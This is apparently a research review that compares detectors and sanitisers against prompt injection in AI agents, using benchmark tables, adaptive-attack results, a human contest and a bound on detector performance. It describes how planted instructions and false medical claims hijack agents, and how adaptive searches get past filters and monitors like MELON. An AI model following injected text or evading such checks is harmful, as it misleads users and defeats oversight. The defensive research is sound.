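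Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, studied this problem in medical systems where several AI agents discuss a patient and agree on a decision. They took 591 exam-style cases and added to each a passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two versions of the passage contained instructions to give that answer, and the other six used persuasion, such as citing a specialist consensus that didn't exist. The table shows how often MDAgents, one of these systems, switched from a correct answer to the attacker's choice, averaged over each group of attacks.

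| Model behind the agents | Planted text | No defence | With PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Instructs | 32% | 2% |
| Qwen | Persuades | 25% | 20% |
| Llama | Instructs | 98% | 2% |
| Llama | Persuades | 48% | 31% |

PromptArmor stopped nearly all of the planted instructions but much less of the planted persuasive text. On two other medical benchmarks, where all of the planted text was persuasive, it flagged nothing.

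One of those benchmarks, MPIB, places an unsafe clinical recommendation in one of the documents the system retrieves. A judge model then rates each answer for harm. Without a defence, 27% to 34% of answers were harmful, depending on the system. MPIB's own sanitiser for retrieved documents changed that share by at most 5 percentage points. A hardened system prompt did no better, and in some tests these defences increased the share of harmful answers.

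A false medical claim harms the patient whether or not it contains an instruction. Without one, it is arguably misinformation rather than prompt injection, and it may be unfair to expect a sanitiser to remove it. However, an operator who has installed a sanitiser might assume that the documents are now safe to rely on.

Removing false claims requires some way of judging what is true. Sakib and colleagues found that models could often do this when asked. Models that had followed a planted passage rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when asked to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. Their defence runs this check on every clinical judgment that might have influenced the decision, removes those that fail, and has the system decide again. It reduced harmful answers on MPIB to between 12% and 20%.

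The check also removes true statements that the model can't confirm. On the exam-style cases, MDAgents with Qwen answered 89% correctly with no added text, 98% with a true note pointing to the right answer, and 93% with both the note and the defence. On the hardest question set, the figures were 37%, 83% and 52%. When the defence removed a true note and the system then answered wrongly, it was usually on a question the system couldn't answer without the note.

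### Instructions that the user wants followed

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in the data. A user might ask it to work through a to-do list, pay a bill according to the supplier's terms, or install a program by following its README. Wang and colleagues assume that "instructions in the data should never be followed", which rules out all three tasks.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built a benchmark for such cases from 89 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. They removed a necessary detail from the user's request and put it somewhere the agent was likely to look, such as a code comment. Next to it they placed an irrelevant instruction that the agent should ignore. Their score is:

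T = U × R

U is the share of tasks that the agent completes after seeing the necessary detail, counting only tasks it could complete when the user's request left nothing out. R is the share of irrelevant instructions that it sees and doesn't carry out. An agent that ignores everything it reads can have an R of 100%, but its U and T will be close to zero.

GPT-5.5 had a U of 85% but an R of only 27%, for a T of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a U of 77% and an R of 94%, for a T of 72%. Mavali and colleagues also tested six defences against prompt injection, which made agents less likely to carry out the irrelevant instructions but often made them miss the necessary details.

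The irrelevant instructions were harmless, so the benchmark doesn't measure security. It does show that some models can tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones when they see the whole task. A sanitiser that removes every instruction before the agent reads the text prevents the agent from making that distinction.

### Visible blocks and silent edits

If a detector blocks an invoice email and the system displays a notice, the user knows something is missing and can open the email or ask an administrator to release it. If a sanitiser deletes the due date, the agent may report that the email doesn't give one, and the user has no reason to doubt it. Similarly, in the medical tests, a record that a detector flagged got no answer, which a doctor would notice, but a record that had lost a true note still got an answer.

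Small deletions can be especially hard to notice. Das and colleagues see it as an advantage that a false positive in CommandSans removes only individual tokens and doesn't stop the agent. But if a supplier writes "do not pay before 14 March" and the sanitiser removes "not", the sentence still reads normally and means the opposite.

Silent errors can also mislead the people who test a defence. Datta and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a low attack success rate and seemed to preserve the user's task well. When they looked at the output, they found that the paraphrasing model had carried out the planted task itself in 82.7% of cases. The agent's own model never received the instruction, so the attack counted as a failure.

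The main argument for accepting these risks is that blocking can deny users a whole document because of one planted sentence. Datta and colleagues give the example of a 50-page financial report. If a detector blocks such documents, anyone who can add a sentence to one can make it unavailable. Losing a few harmless sentences is clearly better than losing all 50 pages when the user wants a summary of the report, but a visible block may be safer than a text with an unmarked gap when the user wants an account number or a drug dose.

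A sanitiser can avoid much of this problem by marking where it cut text. The rules used by Lim and colleagues leave a placeholder, so an agent could tell the user that part of the email is missing. If a sanitiser is only supposed to delete, a program can also check that every remaining word appears in the original in the same order. That would catch an invented due date, but not a missing one.

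## Which family does better against fixed attacks?

Sanitisers have beaten text-reading detectors in most studies that tested both against fixed attacks. They usually let the agent complete more clean tasks, and they also stop more attacks. However, one detector did better on a benchmark that doesn't measure utility, and a version of MELON, which checks the agent's actions, does nearly as well as the sanitisers.

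### AgentDojo

Wang and colleagues ran two detectors and two sanitisers on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent. The table shows their results without an attack and with AgentDojo's tool-knowledge attack, a fixed text that they describe as the benchmark's strongest attack.

| Defence | Family | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.4% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Detector | 71.1% | 38.7% | 35.7% |
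| DataSentinel | Detector | 36.6% | 41.9% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor | Sanitiser | 72.2% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| DataFilter | Sanitiser | 79.4% | 72.4% | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard and PromptArmor differed by only one task in benign utility, but attacks succeeded in 35.7% of cases with Prompt Guard and 0.4% with PromptArmor. Both had lower benign utility than repeating the user's request after each tool output, which needs no second model and gave a benign utility of 82.5% and an attack success rate of 18.9%.

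Prompt Guard did catch another, more overtly worded fixed attack from AgentDojo. It reduced the ASR from 3.2% to 0.2%, but utility under attack fell from 72.3% to 29.5%. Over 949 attacked cases, it stopped about 28 attacks but lost about 406 tasks. It stopped so few attacks because GPT-4o would have ignored most of these injections anyway. With DataFilter, the ASR was 0.1% and utility stayed at 72.7%.

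With DataSentinel, the agent completed 36.6% of clean tasks but 63.0% of tasks that contained the benchmark's simplest injection. This is odd, because adding an injection shouldn't make a detector flag less. Workspace tasks count for more in the attacked cases than in the clean ones, but even if all the completed clean tasks had been in Workspace, this difference in weighting could only have raised the completion rate to about 52%. Something else must have differed between the runs, so the 36.6% may not reliably show how much DataSentinel reduces completion of clean tasks.

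Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared their Tool-Output Firewall with Protect AI's classifier, also on GPT-4o. Their main and more detailed results are slightly inconsistent.

| Defence | Benign utility, main results | ASR, main results | Benign utility, detailed results | ASR, detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% | 83.0% | 34.2% |
| Protect AI detector | 41.5% | 8.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
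| Tool-Output Firewall | 74.1% | 0.0% | 67.7% | 0.01% |

The two sets of ASRs come from different fixed attacks, but that may not fully explain why they differ, since Wang and colleagues found that the two attacks worked about equally well on undefended GPT-4o. The difference in attacks can't explain the two figures for the firewall's benign utility, because those runs had no attack. Depending on which figure is used, the firewall reduced benign utility by 9 or 15 percentage points, while the detector reduced it by about 42. With three open models, the firewall also beat the detector on both measures.

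Bhagwatkar and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the firewall. They blame the firewall for two and the agent's mistakes for the other seven. But the agent also makes mistakes without the firewall, so its mistakes alone don't explain the drop, unless the drop was due to chance.

For comparison, they list published results for MELON, the detector that runs the agent twice. An augmented version had a benign utility of 76.3% and an ASR of 1.3%, close to the firewall's 74.1% and 0.0%. Its utility under attack was lower, at 52.5% compared with the firewall's 69.2%. The weak results for detectors on clean tasks therefore come mainly from those that judge a text by itself.

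Das and colleagues report the most extreme comparison. The detector, Sentinel (unrelated to DataSentinel), reduced the ASR to zero on three agent models. But with Sentinel, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 7, 8 and 9 of the 97 clean tasks, respectively. With CommandSans*, they completed 75, 82 and 72, and the ASR was between 0.7% and 3.5%.

An average can hide a sanitiser's failures in one kind of work. The original CommandSans reduced GPT-4o's ASR in the Slack environment from 92.4% to 12.4%, but in the Travel environment the ASR rose from 11.4% to 22.1%. This may have happened because the sanitiser removed only the more suspicious part of some injections. The rise amounts to 15 more successful attacks out of 140, so chance may also explain some of it.

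### Other benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks to which they added attacks designed to steal data. Undefended GPT-4o had an ASR of 56.1%, which both Protect AI's detector and the firewall reduced to zero. Benign utility was 51.7% without a defence, 6.9% with the detector and 59.1% with the firewall.

The firewall improved utility, and with it the agent did even better when there was an attack, completing 63.9% of tasks. It isn't clear why. The rewriting may help the agent in some way unrelated to security, so this result doesn't show that sanitising has no downsides.

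The next table gives ASRs from the other tests by Das and colleagues. The BIPIA and SEP results are for GPT-4o, and the InjecAgent results are for GPT-4.

| Test | No defence | Sentinel | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, questions about emails | 68.5% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| BIPIA, summaries | 61.5% | 63.0% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| BIPIA, questions about tables | 63.0% | 56.0% | 11.0% | 45.0% |
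| SEP | 68.3% | 67.5% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| InjecAgent, overt wording | 46.4% | 0.9% | 29.1% | 4.6% |

Sentinel did about as well as CommandSans on emails and better than CommandSans*, but it was ineffective on summaries. Its failure on SEP is more understandable, because the instructions planted there are harmless questions and Sentinel is designed to detect malicious instructions.

InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool calls, is the one test where the detector clearly won. Its attacks in the table all begin with the same conspicuous phrase. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard reduced GPT-4o's ASR from 38.6% to 0.1% on attacks with such a phrase, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% on attacks without it. DataFilter reduced ASR to 2.0% or less on both kinds. InjecAgent also doesn't measure utility, so a detector that blocked every text would get a perfect score.

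On the long documents used by Geng and colleagues, neither family did consistently well. DataSentinel flagged every document, injected or clean. Prompt Guard flagged no clean documents but missed between 50% and 99% of the injected ones, depending on the task. Two sanitisers that had done well on AgentDojo did much worse here. The ASR was as high as 30% with DataFilter and ranged from 24% to 75% with PromptArmor. PISanitizer kept the ASR at 1% or less against the same attack.

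### Clean tasks lost for each attack stopped

An operator has to decide whether the attacks a defence stops are worth the tasks it loses. Let π be the share of tasks that contain an injection. Let U₀ and U be benign utility without and with the defence, and let A₀ and A be the ASR without and with it. The number of clean tasks lost for each attack stopped is then:

(U₀ − U)(1 − π) / [(A₀ − A)π]

Suppose an agent handles a million tasks and one in 1,000 contains an injection. With the AgentDojo results of Wang and colleagues, the calculation for Prompt Guard is:

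1. Benign utility falls by 10.3 percentage points, so the agent completes about 102,900 fewer of the 999,000 clean tasks.
2. The ASR falls by 6.8 points, so the detector stops 68 attacks that would have succeeded.
3. Dividing 102,900 by 68 gives about 1,500 clean tasks lost for each attack stopped.

DataFilter loses about 20,000 clean tasks and stops 425 attacks, or about 47 clean tasks lost for each attack stopped. The next table shows how these numbers change with the attack rate.

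| Tasks that contain an injection | Prompt Guard | DataSentinel | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14 | 68 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 750 | 22 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 7,600 | 220 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 | 76,000 | 2,200 | 470 |

When attacks are rare, each tenfold drop in the attack rate raises the number of legitimate tasks lost per attack stopped about tenfold. Prompt Guard loses about 32 times as many as DataFilter at any attack rate, but the rate does affect whether either one is worth using. If a lost task costs the user a dollar's worth of time and one task in 1,000 contains an injection, DataFilter pays for itself if a successful attack would do more than $47 of damage, and Prompt Guard if it would do more than about $1,500.

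The formula leaves out the attacked tasks that an agent completes only because of the sanitiser. DataFilter raised utility under attack by 26.6 points, which makes almost no difference at one injection in 1,000 tasks. But if more than about 7% of tasks contained an injection, the agent would complete more tasks with DataFilter than without it, even before counting the harm prevented.

These numbers are imprecise. DataFilter's two-point loss is two tasks out of 97, and one task more or less would change the 47 clean tasks lost per attack stopped to about 73 or 24. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran undefended GPT-4o three times, the standard deviation in each environment was between 4 and 7 points, so DataFilter's true loss could be zero or several times higher than two points. At one injection in 1,000 tasks, their firewall would lose about 155 clean tasks per attack stopped according to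 their main results, and about 450 according to their detailed results.

The number of clean tasks lost per attack stopped also depends on how often the agent would have followed the injection without a defence. Undefended Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ASR of only 5.0% in the tests by Das and colleagues. CommandSans* reduced this to 0.7%, but the agent completed four fewer of the 97 clean tasks. At the same attack rate, that is about 980 clean tasks lost per attack stopped. A good sanitiser on a model that resists most fixed attacks can therefore lose nearly as many clean tasks per attack stopped as a poor detector on a model that doesn't.

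### Would other testers get the same result?

Researchers who had built a sanitiser ran all of these head-to-head tests. They had more reason to set up their own defence well than a rival's, and probably knew better how to do it. DataFilter and PromptArmor did worst in the tests by Geng and colleagues, who were presenting a third sanitiser, although the length of the documents probably explains much of that.

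Wang and colleagues' rebuilt PromptArmor had an ASR of 0.4%, close to the published 0.47%, so their change to its prompt doesn't seem to have weakened it against this attack. But the change may have affected benign utility, so the nine-point loss they report may not apply to the original PromptArmor.

In AgentDojo tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues found that utility fell from 74.2% to 72.2% with Prompt Guard, but to 39.2% with either Protect AI's detector or PIGuard. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar utility of 41.5% for Protect AI's detector with GPT-4o. Because the two results are close and Nasr and colleagues were not presenting a defence of their own, the large drop in utility with Protect AI's detector is unlikely to be the result of a biased test.

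PIGuard's result is compatible with its fairly good performance on NotInject, where it flagged 12.7% of texts. At that rate, it would interrupt about half of all tasks with five tool outputs, if its errors were independent.

Prompt Guard lowered clean-task success by 2 points in one study and 10 in the other, a difference that may come from the agent models or from how each team passed text to the detector. If the smaller loss also applied to GPT-4o, and Prompt Guard still stopped the same share of attacks, then at one injection in 1,000 tasks it would lose about 300 clean tasks per attack stopped, down from about 1,500. That would still be several times DataFilter's 47, mostly because of the attacks Prompt Guard misses.

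Wang and colleagues report utility of 66.0% with PromptArmor and 76.3% with DataFilter, both sanitisers, and the figures appear to come from the same setup with Gemini. Prompt Guard reduced utility less than PromptArmor did, so sanitisers don't always preserve utility better than detectors.

Another limitation is that most of these results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and many of the same fixed attacks fail against newer models. Geng and colleagues tested undefended GPT-5 on six kinds of long-document task. The ASR was at most 1% on four of them and 13% on questions about research papers, but 68% when the model had to write the next line of a program. Against these attacks, a sanitiser might therefore help a coding agent a lot but add almost nothing for an agent that only summarises reports.

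### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in three of the benchmarks used for these comparisons. Their fixes to AgentDojo's overwritten task data and overly strict scoring rules hardly change the comparison between the two families. On the corrected version with GPT-4o, utility under attack was 39.7% with Protect AI's detector and 72.6% with the firewall. But the fixes remove most of the firewall's advantage over no defence on this measure, since the undefended agent now scores 72.2%. The corrected rules can credit an agent with the user's task even if it also carries out the attacker's goal, so utility under attack has to be read together with the ASR. The ASR was 34.3% without a defence and 0.01% with the firewall.

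The faults in Agent Security Bench, which simulates agents in ten fields, are more serious. It adds the attacker's tool to the tools the agent has chosen for each step, then counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, GPT-4o's undefended ASR fell from about 70% to 9%, but Llama 3.3's fell only from 63% to 53%. An agent also gets full marks for utility if it calls the right tools in any order, so a model can score 100% by calling every tool.

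Das and colleagues report that, on the original version of this benchmark, GPT-4o's ASR was 25.3% with Sentinel and 1.3% with CommandSans, but the two figures measure different things. The Sentinel figure comes from running the agent, while the CommandSans figure is an estimate from the tool outputs that counts an attack as successful if the sanitiser left any of the injection in place. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the agent with their own sanitiser, they got an ASR of 16.3%. They recommend that researchers stop using the results of both this benchmark and InjecAgent.

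DataSentinel halved benign utility on AgentDojo but barely changed GPT-4o's score on AlpacaEval2, which Wang and colleagues used as a second test of utility. Only 208 of AlpacaEval2's 805 tasks come with any data, so a detector that checks only the data can't affect the other 597. Wang and colleagues average the two benchmarks in their overview, which understates how much the detectors would reduce the utility of an agent that constantly reads tool outputs.

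### Comparing defences at the same utility

These studies report results for each detector at only one threshold, so a different setting might have given it a better result. A fair test would adjust each detector's threshold until the agent completed as many clean tasks as it does with the sanitiser, and then compare attack success rates.

Some of the detectors would probably still have a higher ASR than DataFilter at the same benign utility. Prompt Guard had a lower benign utility than DataFilter and a higher ASR. To match DataFilter's utility, it would have to flag less text, so it would catch no more attacks and its ASR would stay at 35.7% or rise. The same reasoning applies to Protect AI's detector and the firewall. Adjusting their thresholds can't close the gap with DataFilter, although chance differences between runs could change its size.

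Sentinel is different because it had a lower ASR than CommandSans*. At a higher threshold, it might have let the agent complete 75 clean tasks and still stopped most attacks, or it might have missed nearly all of them. Das and colleagues tested only the setting that blocked almost everything, so their AgentDojo results don't show which would have happened.

A detector's results also depend on what the system does after a flag. A fair comparison would test each detector twice, once with the system stopping the whole run and once with it withholding only the flagged text. This would separate losses caused by the detector from losses caused by how the system handles a flag.

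It would also need many more than 97 tasks. If the agent completes about 80% of tasks, reliably detecting a two-point difference in benign utility would take roughly 6,300 independent tasks for each defence. Running both defences on the same tasks would reduce that number, but probably not below a thousand. The tasks should include to-do lists, long documents and code, where the existing sanitisers have done worst. The agent should be a current model.

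Finally, someone with no stake in either family should choose the settings on one set of texts and test them on another. Even then, the result would apply only to fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack in the first table had an ASR of 0% against DataFilter, but an attacker who adapted to the filter reached 83%.

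## Does either defence survive an attacker who adapts?

Neither defence has withstood adaptive attackers in published tests. Given hundreds of attempts and detailed feedback, automated attackers succeeded in 70% to 95% of cases against most of the detectors and sanitisers tested, including some that had stopped every fixed attack. The defences do raise the number of attempts an attacker needs, but how much this helps depends on how many attempts real attackers get and how much of the results they can see.

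### Up to 800 attempts on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues tested five detectors on 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the Slack, Travel and Workspace environments. The attacker used an automated search that could run the defended agent up to 800 times per scenario, each time on a new version of the injected text. The attacker saw the agent's response and, for the detectors that only read text, the detector's flag and confidence score.

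Wang and colleagues report results of the same search against two sanitisers. One of the researchers who built the search supplied these results, which appear to come from the same setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Model Armor, in the table below, is a commercial filter from Google.

| Defence | Family | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
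|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| MELON | Detector | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptArmor | Sanitiser | Not reported | 93% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
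| DataFilter | Sanitiser | Not reported | 83% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The medians exclude scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate how hard the attack is, most of all for PIGuard. Half of the successful searches against Gemini needed fewer than 50 queries, whichever detector was in place. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The GPT-5 Mini results show how little a fixed attack can reveal about a newer model. The fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so a test with that attack alone would have made every defence look both perfect and unnecessary. Without a defence, the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The rate was the same with Prompt Guard and six points higher with Protect AI's detector, but that increase is only about five scenarios and is probably due to chance. PIGuard and Model Armor reduced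 the rate. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on both models, but it also nearly halved the number of clean tasks that Gemini completed. A detector that flags that much text will stop some adapted attacks along with the harmless text. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard's resistance would last if an operator tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate. DataFilter let more attacks through but did not measurably reduce utility in the same setup, so it offers the better trade-off, although an 83% attack success rate is still poor.

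Two of the detectors rely partly on secrecy. One of them, MELON, compares the agent's actions with those of a second run whose prompt the attacker can't see. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 95% of scenarios when the attacker had full knowledge of the paper and the code, and still succeeded in 76% when the attacker wasn't told about MELON.

DataSentinel keeps a random string secret. Nasr and colleagues tested it outside AgentDojo, on pairs of classification tasks in which the user asks for one task and the attacker tries to make the model do the other. Their automated attacker got past the detector every time, and the hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

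### Tests by the developers of sanitisers

Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of how DataFilter works to write their own attacks on it. These attacks succeeded in 0.0% of AgentDojo cases and in at most 1.0% of cases on SEP, which tests whether a model separates instructions from data. The automated search reached 83% against the same filter. Nobody revised the hand-written attacks after seeing them fail. A low figure from a test like this shows that the developers' first attack ideas didn't work, which is much weaker evidence than the word "adaptive" suggests.

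Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested PromptArmor and their own Tool-Output Firewall in AgentDojo's Slack environment. They began with the benchmark's fixed attack, tried seven new fixed templates on the cases where it failed, and then used an adaptive attacker on the cases where the templates also failed. The adaptive attacker knew the defence, saw its feedback and had ten rounds.

| Share of cases in which the attack succeeded | PromptArmor | Tool-Output Firewall |
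|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Added by the seven new templates | 64.0% | 12.5% |
| Added by the adaptive attacker | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came against the new templates, before the attacker adapted. Its low attack success rate in other studies therefore depended heavily on which fixed attack those studies used. The firewall's developers wrote the templates, and another team might have written ones that favoured PromptArmor.

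The firewall's 30% attack success rate is the best result for a sanitiser that uses a language model in any of these adaptive tests, but the adaptive attacker had only ten rounds. In those rounds, it broke a fifth of the cases that had survived the first two stages. The search by Nasr and colleagues had up to 80 times as many attempts per scenario. The Slack test doesn't show how the firewall would perform against that many attempts, but the attack success rate would probably be at least 30%. Similarly, expert testers succeeded once in 360 attempts against CommandSans, but the search could make more attempts than that on a single scenario.

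Datta and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the weights of every model in the system. They report that DataSentinel failed 100% of the time against an adaptive attack. They also tested their own sanitiser, SONAR, with an adaptive attack that targets the scores from its inference model. An injection can't hijack that model, but an attacker may still find text that it scores as harmless. The near-zero attack success rates they report for SONAR come from their comparison with nine other defences, not from the adaptive test.

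### Comparing the same cases with and without a defence

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six adaptive attacks on two small open models. In all six, the attacker could see only how the agent behaved, and the strongest attack was allowed 200 queries per case.

The fixed attacks covered 420 AgentDojo cases, but the adaptive ones covered only 40 because of their cost. He and colleagues chose those 40 from cases in which the undefended agent had already followed a simple fixed attack. The rise in attack success against PIGuard on the Qwen model, from an average of 3.3% with fixed attacks to 50.0% with the strongest adaptive attack, therefore reflects both adaptation and the choice of easier targets. It is fairer to compare each detector's results with those of the undefended agent on the same 40 cases.

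| Defence | Fixed attacks, average, Qwen | Strongest adaptive attack, Qwen | Strongest adaptive attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 30.0% | 32.5% |

PIGuard stopped about nine in ten of the fixed attacks that would have succeeded on Qwen. Against the strongest adaptive attack, it stopped 3 of the 23 attempts that would have succeeded on Qwen and none of the 14 on Llama. MELON stopped 11 of the 23 on Qwen and 1 of the 14 on Llama. With so few cases, the differences between detectors are uncertain, but all of them protected less well against this attack than against fixed ones.

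These attacks were also weaker than the search by Nasr and colleagues, which succeeded against undefended Gemini in every scenario. The strongest attack here failed on 17 of the 40 cases even with no defence, although a simple fixed attack had already worked on all of them. The results therefore probably make every defence in the table look more effective than it is.

### Human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants submitted one text at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know whether a defence was in place, and they got no detector scores.

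The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently and the search had one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person with less information can therefore match an automated attacker that sees the detector's scores.

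Most individual submissions failed. In the scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON is therefore a large obstacle for an attacker with a few tries, but contestants together still produced 69 successful injections against it.

By the same measure, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without the text detector Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. A detector is very unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each version and how much practice they had. The same problem could distort the MELON figures, and the contest tested each defence on only one pairing of user task and attacker goal. The results are good evidence that people can get past these defences, but not of how much each defence slows them down.

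### Web pages screened by BrowseSafe-Guard

The most informative test of a detector comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured success at several points during the attacker's search for a working injection. Their adaptive attacker, BrowseSafe-Adapt, starts with an injection from the BrowseSafe++ dataset, revises it after each failure using a record of what the agent did, and stops after 64 attempts. The test covered 1,024 tasks. One pair of runs used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent, once with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page in Markdown form and once without it.

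| Attempts allowed | ASR without the detector | ASR with the detector | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original injection) | 4.0% | 1.4% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 10% |

The detector prevented two-thirds of successful attacks when the attacker had one attempt and a tenth when the attacker had 64. About 41 of the 1,024 original injections worked without the detector, and 14 worked with it. The detector flagged 94.5% of the pages with original injections, and if it had stopped 94.5% of the 41 that worked, only about two would have remained. Injections that work may be harder to detect than injections that don't. Another possible reason is that some attacks only need to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do. In either case, a detector's recall on a collection of mostly ineffective attacks can overstate how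 much harm it prevents.

With the detector, the attacker's mean number of attempts rose from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failure as 64 attempts, and the agent's completion rate on clean tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. An operator would therefore lose about one clean task in 15, while the attacker would need less than twice as many attempts on average.

Some attacker goals require only a false or altered answer, and others require an action, such as sending a message. For goals that required an action, the detector reduced the ASR after 64 attempts from 82.1% to 66.7%. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks of this kind, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

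Replacing the agent's model made much more difference than adding the detector. With no detector, the same attack procedure succeeded on 65.2% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. For goals that required an action, the rates were 28.5% and 7.9%. The other five agents had overall rates between 78.8% and 95.4%.

### Why adaptation works

A detector's recall and false positive rate depend on how much attacks differ from clean text. The size of that difference sets a limit that no detector can exceed. Let P(x) be the share of attacks that consist of text x, and Q(x) the share of clean texts that do. The total variation distance between them is:

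TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible texts. The distance is 0 if attacks and clean texts have exactly the same distribution, and 1 if no text ever occurs in both. It also equals the largest possible value of P(D) − Q(D) for any set of texts D. If D is the set of texts that a detector flags, P(D) is its recall and Q(D) is its false positive rate. Therefore:

recall − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

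Suppose that emails come in only three kinds, with these invented shares:

| Kind of text | Clean emails | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt command to an AI | 1% | 80% | 5% |
| Ordinary request | 29% | 20% | 60% |
| Plain statement | 70% | 0% | 35% |

For the fixed attacks, the distance is ½ · (0.79 + 0.09 + 0.70) = 0.79. A detector that flags only overt commands reaches this limit, with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1%. For the adapted attacks, the distance is ½ · (0.04 + 0.31 + 0.35) = 0.35. The same detector now has a recall of 5%. Flagging ordinary requests as well would raise recall to 65% and the FPR to 30%. No detector that uses only the kind of text can have a recall more than 35 percentage points above its FPR on these attacks.

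The limit is loose at low false positive rates. With a distance of 0.35 and an FPR of 1%, it would allow a recall of 36%, but the best detector in the example reaches only 5%. An agent that reads many texts per task needs an FPR well below 1%, so an attacker can make a detector useless without making attacks look entirely ordinary. Nasr and colleagues saw the same problem in practice. Many of their successful attack texts showed no obvious ill intent, and they concluded that the detectors couldn't flag them without also flagging much more harmless text.

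The same limit applies to a sanitiser that judges each sentence by its wording. The share of planted sentences it deletes can exceed the share of harmless sentences it deletes by at most the statistical distance between the two kinds of sentence.

A detector can have a higher limit if it sees more than the text. If it also sees the user's request, P and Q describe pairs of a text and a request, and the distance between P and Q is at least as large as it is for the texts alone. He et al. argue informally for a related idea. The attacker controls the text but can't change what the user asked for, so a defence should check whether the agent's next action follows from the request.

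An attacker can also succeed without reducing the distance. The limit applies to the best possible detector, and real detectors make additional mistakes. For example, an attacker might find a text that a particular classifier passes even though it is nothing like ordinary email. Retraining could fix this kind of mistake, but it cannot overcome a small distance.

He and colleagues have some evidence that retraining helps, although they trained the agent's own model and not a detector. After training on fixed attacks only, the model still had an ASR of 50.0% (20 of 40 cases) against their strongest adaptive attack. Training on a varied set of automatically generated attacks reduced this to 17.5% (seven cases), and also training the model to reason about whether its actions followed from the user's request reduced it to 7.5% (three cases). The attacker adapted to each version separately, so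 much of the original weakness seems to have been correctable, at least against an attacker with 200 queries.

### An attack still has to work

One could reply that an attacker can't make an injection completely ordinary, because it must still redirect the agent. If attacks had the same distribution as clean emails, they would almost never make the agent forward the mailbox, because clean emails almost never do.

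This reply also has a precise form. Let A be the share of attack texts that make the undefended agent carry out the attacker's goal, and let B be the share of clean texts that lead to the same action by accident. The agent's behaviour depends on the text, so it can't separate the two groups better than the best detector can. Therefore:

TV(P, Q) ≥ A − B

If attacks succeed 80% of the time and clean texts lead to the same action 1% of the time, the total variation distance between the distributions of attack and clean texts is at least 0.79. A detector could achieve 80% recall at a 1% FPR by running the agent on each text in a sealed copy of its environment and flagging the text if the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

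On 82.8% of the tasks, a page got past BrowseSafe-Guard and hijacked the agent. If most of those attacks would work again on a second run, the pages were still very different from clean ones. In that case, the detector failed because it had not learned to recognise the difference, and a better one could in principle have caught most of them.

Nobody knows how to build that detector in full, because the defender doesn't know the attacker's goal in advance. The same action can be theft in one task and what the user wanted in another. MELON's second run is only a substitute for knowing the goal, and attackers found texts that it misclassifies.

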